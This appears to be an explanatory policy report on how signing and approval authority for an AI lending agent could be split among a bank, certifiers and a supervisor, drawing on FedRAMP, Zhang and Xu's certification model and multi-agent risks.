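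| Thresholds, such as 20 refusals an hour per reviewer and 500,000 euros in loans a day | Supervisor | Supervisor or a court | Supervisor |
| Trust list of certifiers | Supervisor | Supervisor or a court | Supervisor, if it ignored warnings about a certifier |
| Assessment of version 4.2 of the agent | Certifier | Certifier, or the supervisor by suspending the certifier | Certifier for its tests, bank for the evidence it supplied |
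| Limit of 200,000 euros a day | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Tuesday's log | Bank | Nobody, though the bank can add a signed correction | Bank |

Before paying out a loan, the bank's payment software checks that the certificate covers the running version of the agent, that the certifier is on the supervisor's list, and that the loan keeps the day's total within the smaller limit. That evening the supervisor's software checks the log. Reviewing Tuesday's 140 refusals at no more than 20 an hour takes at least seven hours, so the log fails if it shows one reviewer working for three hours.

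This division limits the damage one bad signer can do. If the certifier skipped its tests, the supervisor suspends it and the bank needs a new certificate, but the thresholds and logs remain valid. Someone who stole the bank's signing key could forge a log but couldn't raise the ceiling or certify a new version.

Some harm can still be missing from every party's files. For example, the log format might have no field for applications that lapse because a document is missing. The bank could then fill in every field honestly, the certifier could find the log complete, and the supervisor's thresholds could cover only refusals. Thirty applicants a day could get no answer without any signer being at fault. The supervisor should be responsible for such gaps because it chooses the format and sets the thresholds. It could look for them by tracing the invented applications from its spot checks through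 all the files.

Ruan's design for whole businesses run by AI agents also follows the principle that no agent should judge its own work. A separate branch verifies each result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, whereas the bank's design checks most refusals only afterwards. Ruan's paper is not peer-reviewed, and it illustrates the design with a scenario instead of testing it in a trial. Ruan works for the foundation behind the token that the system would use.

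### Tighten-only limits

Under a tighten-only rule, a lower signer may make a limit stricter but never looser. Applying the smaller of the supervisor's ceiling and the bank's limit already does this, and the method works for any number of levels. If the bank's limit is 200,000 euros and its consumer credit department signs 80,000, the agent stops at 80,000, but if the department signs 300,000, the agent still stops at 200,000. For a minimum, such as a fairness score of 70, the software applies the largest number signed.

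For some fields, neither a higher nor a lower value is stricter. Keeping logs for five years instead of one, for example, gives the supervisor more evidence but exposes customers' data for longer. The format therefore has to mark each field as a maximum, a minimum or a fixed value.

Tightening a rule can also hurt people who never agreed to the change. If the agent normally lends 150,000 euros a day and the bank cuts the limit to 100,000, sound loans worth 50,000 euros are added to a queue every day. After thirty days, the backlog is 1.5 million euros.

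Raising a ceiling takes time because the bank has to ask the supervisor. If the bank wants 600,000 euros a day for a holiday campaign, it might wait ten working days for a decision. A mistake by the supervisor is worse, because no bank can correct it. If the supervisor types 50,000 instead of 500,000, every lending agent in the country stops at 50,000, so changes to ceilings need the same advance notice as changes to other thresholds.

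### Three signatures out of five

A few decisions are too serious for one signer to make alone, such as raising the ceiling for every bank, adding a certifier to the trust list or restarting an agent after an emergency stop. Software can reject such an approval unless it carries valid signatures from at least three of five named keys. The key holders might be two departments of the supervisor, the data protection authority, a certifier that doesn't work for the bank, and a consumer organisation.

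Requiring three of five signatures can be safer than relying on a single key, and more available. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing at least three of the five is about 1 in 100,000. If each holder independently answers within an hour 90% of the time, at least three will do so 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time.

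The calculation holds only if failures are independent. If one ministry stores all five keys on one server, a thief needs to break in only once. Key holders can also fail together, because one who sees two signatures may add a third without reading the file.

Approval takes as long as the third-fastest holder takes to reply. If replies arrive after 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 hours, approval takes four hours, and the agent would decide about 40 applications in that time. Waiting for all five would take 30 hours.

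Deadlock occurs when three holders refuse or disappear. A refusal may be right, but the rules need a way to replace a missing holder without the missing signatures, such as a court appointment. Stopping an agent should need only one signature, since waiting for three could prolong the harm. This leads to more mistaken stops, as when several parties can each revoke the bank's permit, and the bank would need three signatures to restart after each one.

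### FedRAMP and the OSCAL format

The US government already divides its approval of cloud services in much this way. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011, and Congress put it into law in late 2022, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, runs the program.

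The format is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. According to Elevate's *OSCAL*, NIST created it to record security controls and their assessments in files that software can read.

| Task | In FedRAMP | In the bank's design |
|---|---|---|
| Write the format | NIST | Standards body |
| Set requirements and recognise assessors | FedRAMP | Supervisor |
| Assess the system | Independent assessor that the provider hires and pays | Licensed certifier |
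| Supply the evidence | Cloud provider | Bank as developer |
| Decide to use the system | Each agency, in a signed letter | Bank as deployer |

FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider responsible for everything in its application, including information supplied by an assessor or consultant. Assessors used to apply on providers' behalf, but FedRAMP now forbids this because it confused people about who was responsible. For the most sensitive services, the independent assessment must be less than three months old, and the provider must have checked the whole package within the previous seven days.

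The power to revoke is divided in the same way. An agency can withdraw its own authorisation, and FedRAMP can suspend or revoke a service's certification. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme accepts findings only from assessors it recognises, and an assessor that loses recognition twice can never regain it.

FedRAMP also checks that someone responds for each service. On 7 July 2026, it emailed every provider's security contact in a quarterly test, and it sent reminders to those who did not reply. A FedRAMP notice (2026) lists the providers that still had not answered as pending revocation and gives them until 4 August to respond. A supervisor could run the same test on AI certifiers at almost no cost.

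The programme treats tightening in nearly the opposite way from the bank's design. FedRAMP (2026) forbids agencies to demand more information from a certified provider than the programme requires, unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Without this rule, a provider with fifty agency customers might have to prepare fifty sets of documents. The bank bears much of the burden of a tighter limit on itself, whereas an agency's extra demands burden the provider. A sensible rule would let signers tighten their own limits freely but require them to justify tightening someone else's.

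### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

By mid-2024 FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedScoop reports 49 authorisations in fiscal 2024 and 114 by July of fiscal 2025. GSA estimates that the average authorisation time fell from over a year to about five weeks.

Faster handling of applications under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, must explain nearly all of the increase. The increase followed the March 2025 launch of FedRAMP 20x, a new route that relies on automated evidence instead of long written descriptions, but the 20x pilot had approved only four services by July (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) also credits that year's progress particularly to Rev5 reviews.

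Faster reviews aren't necessarily as careful as before. ProPublica reports that the programme has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told reporters that it was now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that oversight had become stronger.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) went further by opening 20x to all cloud providers and publishing the rules themselves in JSON, a common format for structured data. The rules bind everyone from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. The most sensitive services cannot use 20x yet, but FedScoop reports that a pilot for them will start between October 2026 and March 2027.

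More than 500 services hold FedRAMP Rev5 certifications, and existing providers resisted the move to machine-readable files. A January proposal would have made them switch by 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Signals Acceleration of Requirements for Machine-Readable Packages in the Rev5 Process*. Most commenters objected that they had spent years building manual processes. In its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), FedRAMP kept the full requirement only for the most sensitive class and moved the deadlines into 2027.

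FedRAMP also declined to build conversion software, which it said would take several years and three to five times its budget. It is relying instead on companies and non-profits such as the OSCAL Foundation. An AI supervisor that adopted a standard format would face the same problem, because the body that signs off on a format doesn't pay to convert everyone's records to it.

### When every signer relies on another

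A FedRAMP case shows that several signatures can provide less assurance than one thorough check. ProPublica investigated GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined GCC High, and the Justice Department then did its own review and authorised it in early 2020. Other agencies took that authorisation as a sign that the product met federal standards.

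FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams from Microsoft showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and ended it in October 2023 without getting enough detail. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft either. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that no standard for the diagrams existed.

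At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings. He later told ProPublica that an agency that chooses the auditors and then rejects their answers has itself to blame. A year later FedRAMP authorised GCC High, largely because so many agencies already used it, and attached a report warning of unknown risks. GSA now says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so.

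If four independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000. If the other three rely on the first, the chance rises to 1 in 10, even though the file still has four signatures.

California already makes auditors state what they did not assess. Each of the bank's signed files should also list the findings the signer took from someone else. Provisional permission should expire before a system becomes too widespread to switch off. FedRAMP's 2026 rules advise agencies not to use a service in the lowest class for more than 12 months unless its provider is seeking a higher one.

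### Matching the signatures to the risk

Having several parties sign is worth the cost only where the possible harm is large enough. The bank's agent handles about 91,000 applications a year. If it wrongly refuses 1% of applicants and each loses 500 euros, the yearly harm is about 456,000 euros, so certification costing 60,000 euros pays for itself if it prevents about 13% of that harm. If another agent drafts the same number of letters a year and 1% contain a mistake that costs 5 euros to correct, the harm is under 5,000 euros and the bank's own signature is enough.

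Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use expected risk as the test for a certificate. They ask whether a platform may block an AI agent that a customer has authorised to use her account. Such an agent might, for example, log in to the bank's website and apply for a loan in the customer's name.

If a bank may always block a customer's AI agent, developers have little reason to invest in good agents, because the bank can lock them out later. If the customer may use any agent she likes, developers will spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. A compromise is to allow the bank to block uncertified agents, but not to block certified ones merely because they are machines.

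In the model, the expected harm K falls as the developer invests an amount i in the agent:

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

Here ρ₀ is the harm expected with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. The agent qualifies if K(i) is at most a threshold K̄, so the developer must invest at least (ρ₀/K̄ − 1)/ρ₁. With Zhang and Xu's values of ρ₀ = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 2, a threshold of 0.05 requires an investment of 1, and a threshold of 0.03 requires 2.

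In Zhang and Xu's simulation, total welfare is 8.78 when the platform decides, 8.99 when the user decides and 9.86 under the best threshold, which is about 0.03. The best possible outcome is 10.90. Any threshold between 0.022 and 0.047 produces higher welfare than letting the platform or the user decide. A looser threshold does little to reduce risk, and a stricter one is too burdensome. Most of the gain comes from the developer's confidence that the platform won't lock its agent out, and only a little from lower risk. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the model, not to predict how real platforms would perform.

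Inaccurate tests make certification more expensive for safe agents. If a test's error has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the certifier wants to be 95% sure that an agent meets the best threshold, the agent must reduce its risk to about 0.022, which raises the required investment from 1.96 to about 2.9.

Zhang and Xu would let platforms certify low-risk agents themselves, but prefer independent certifiers under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it judges. A bank that sells its own loan assistant would be such a platform. Zhang and Xu also suggest making certifiers liable for grossly negligent reviews. This would not cover ordinary carelessness, and lawmakers could reasonably set a stricter rule.

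Expected risk is a poor guide to rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing a billion euros has an expected cost of 100,000 euros a year, which is less than the harm from the bank's refusals, but nobody could undo the loss. Requiring approval from three of five signers makes most sense for systems that could cause such a loss, just as AIGA's risk tiers reserve human approval for the most dangerous agents.

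### Certificates that cross borders

If the bank starts lending in a second country, that country's supervisor has to decide which signatures to accept. It can adopt the format without trusting anybody's judgement, and it should keep its own thresholds, which reflect its own voters' choices. The assessment is harder to accept because that means trusting someone else's judgement.

A certificate that records only a pass is of little use abroad. If it gives the ratio between men's and women's wrongful refusals as 0.67, a country that requires at least 0.60 can accept the agent and one that requires at least 0.80 can reject it, without repeating the test. But the result describes applicants in the first country, and the agent may misread payslips in the second, so the supervisor there still needs a smaller test on local cases.

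FedRAMP's experience suggests that recognition is difficult even within one government. Every agency must still complete its own authorisation. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed letting agencies rely on existing outside assessments when they pilot services for low-risk uses. But FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that no participant in the first 20x pilot wanted to reuse assessments such as SOC 2, a common private security audit. Foreign certifiers would face further doubts, since FedRAMP already collects declarations of foreign ownership or influence from its assessors.

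Recognition also spreads mistakes, because a host country that keeps its own copy of the home supervisor's trust list may be slow to remove a discredited certifier. The two supervisors could agree to tell each other about any removal within a day, and each should keep the right to suspend a certifier immediately.

### Many certified agents at once

Each of these signatures covers only one agent. Suppose a customer's agent applies to fifty banks in the same minute for 8,000 euros each. Every bank's agent checks the credit register, finds no other loans and approves. A minute later the customer owes 400,000 euros, although each agent complied with its certificate and stayed within its limit.

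Preventing this requires a limit that applies across banks. The supervisor could sign a ceiling for each borrower, and the credit register could reserve the requested amount as soon as a bank asks about an applicant. A budget-sum check stops sub-agents from overspending together in much the same way. The register's operator would sign the running total, because no single bank can see it.

Refusals can spread similarly. If every lending agent treats a refusal elsewhere as a warning, one bank's mistaken refusal could lead all fifty banks to reject the applicant. Certifiers could test agents together in a simulated market, but fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and some faults may appear only when three or more interact.

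*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) studies the same problem in buildings, where agents from different suppliers may control heating and energy use. The paper proposes a small set of rules that bind every agent and are harder to change than everyday rules such as tariffs. An independent simulation of the building would check each command and block any that broke the rules before the equipment carried it out.

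Ghoroghi accepts that the simulation can be wrong, so someone has to audit it, declare its margin of error and hear appeals when it blocks a sound command. The proposal is an untested research agenda. It also leaves open who is accountable when several compliant agents cause harm that none of them chose. In the fifty-loans case, the supervisor would be the natural party to hold accountable, since only it had the authority to sign a limit for all the banks together.
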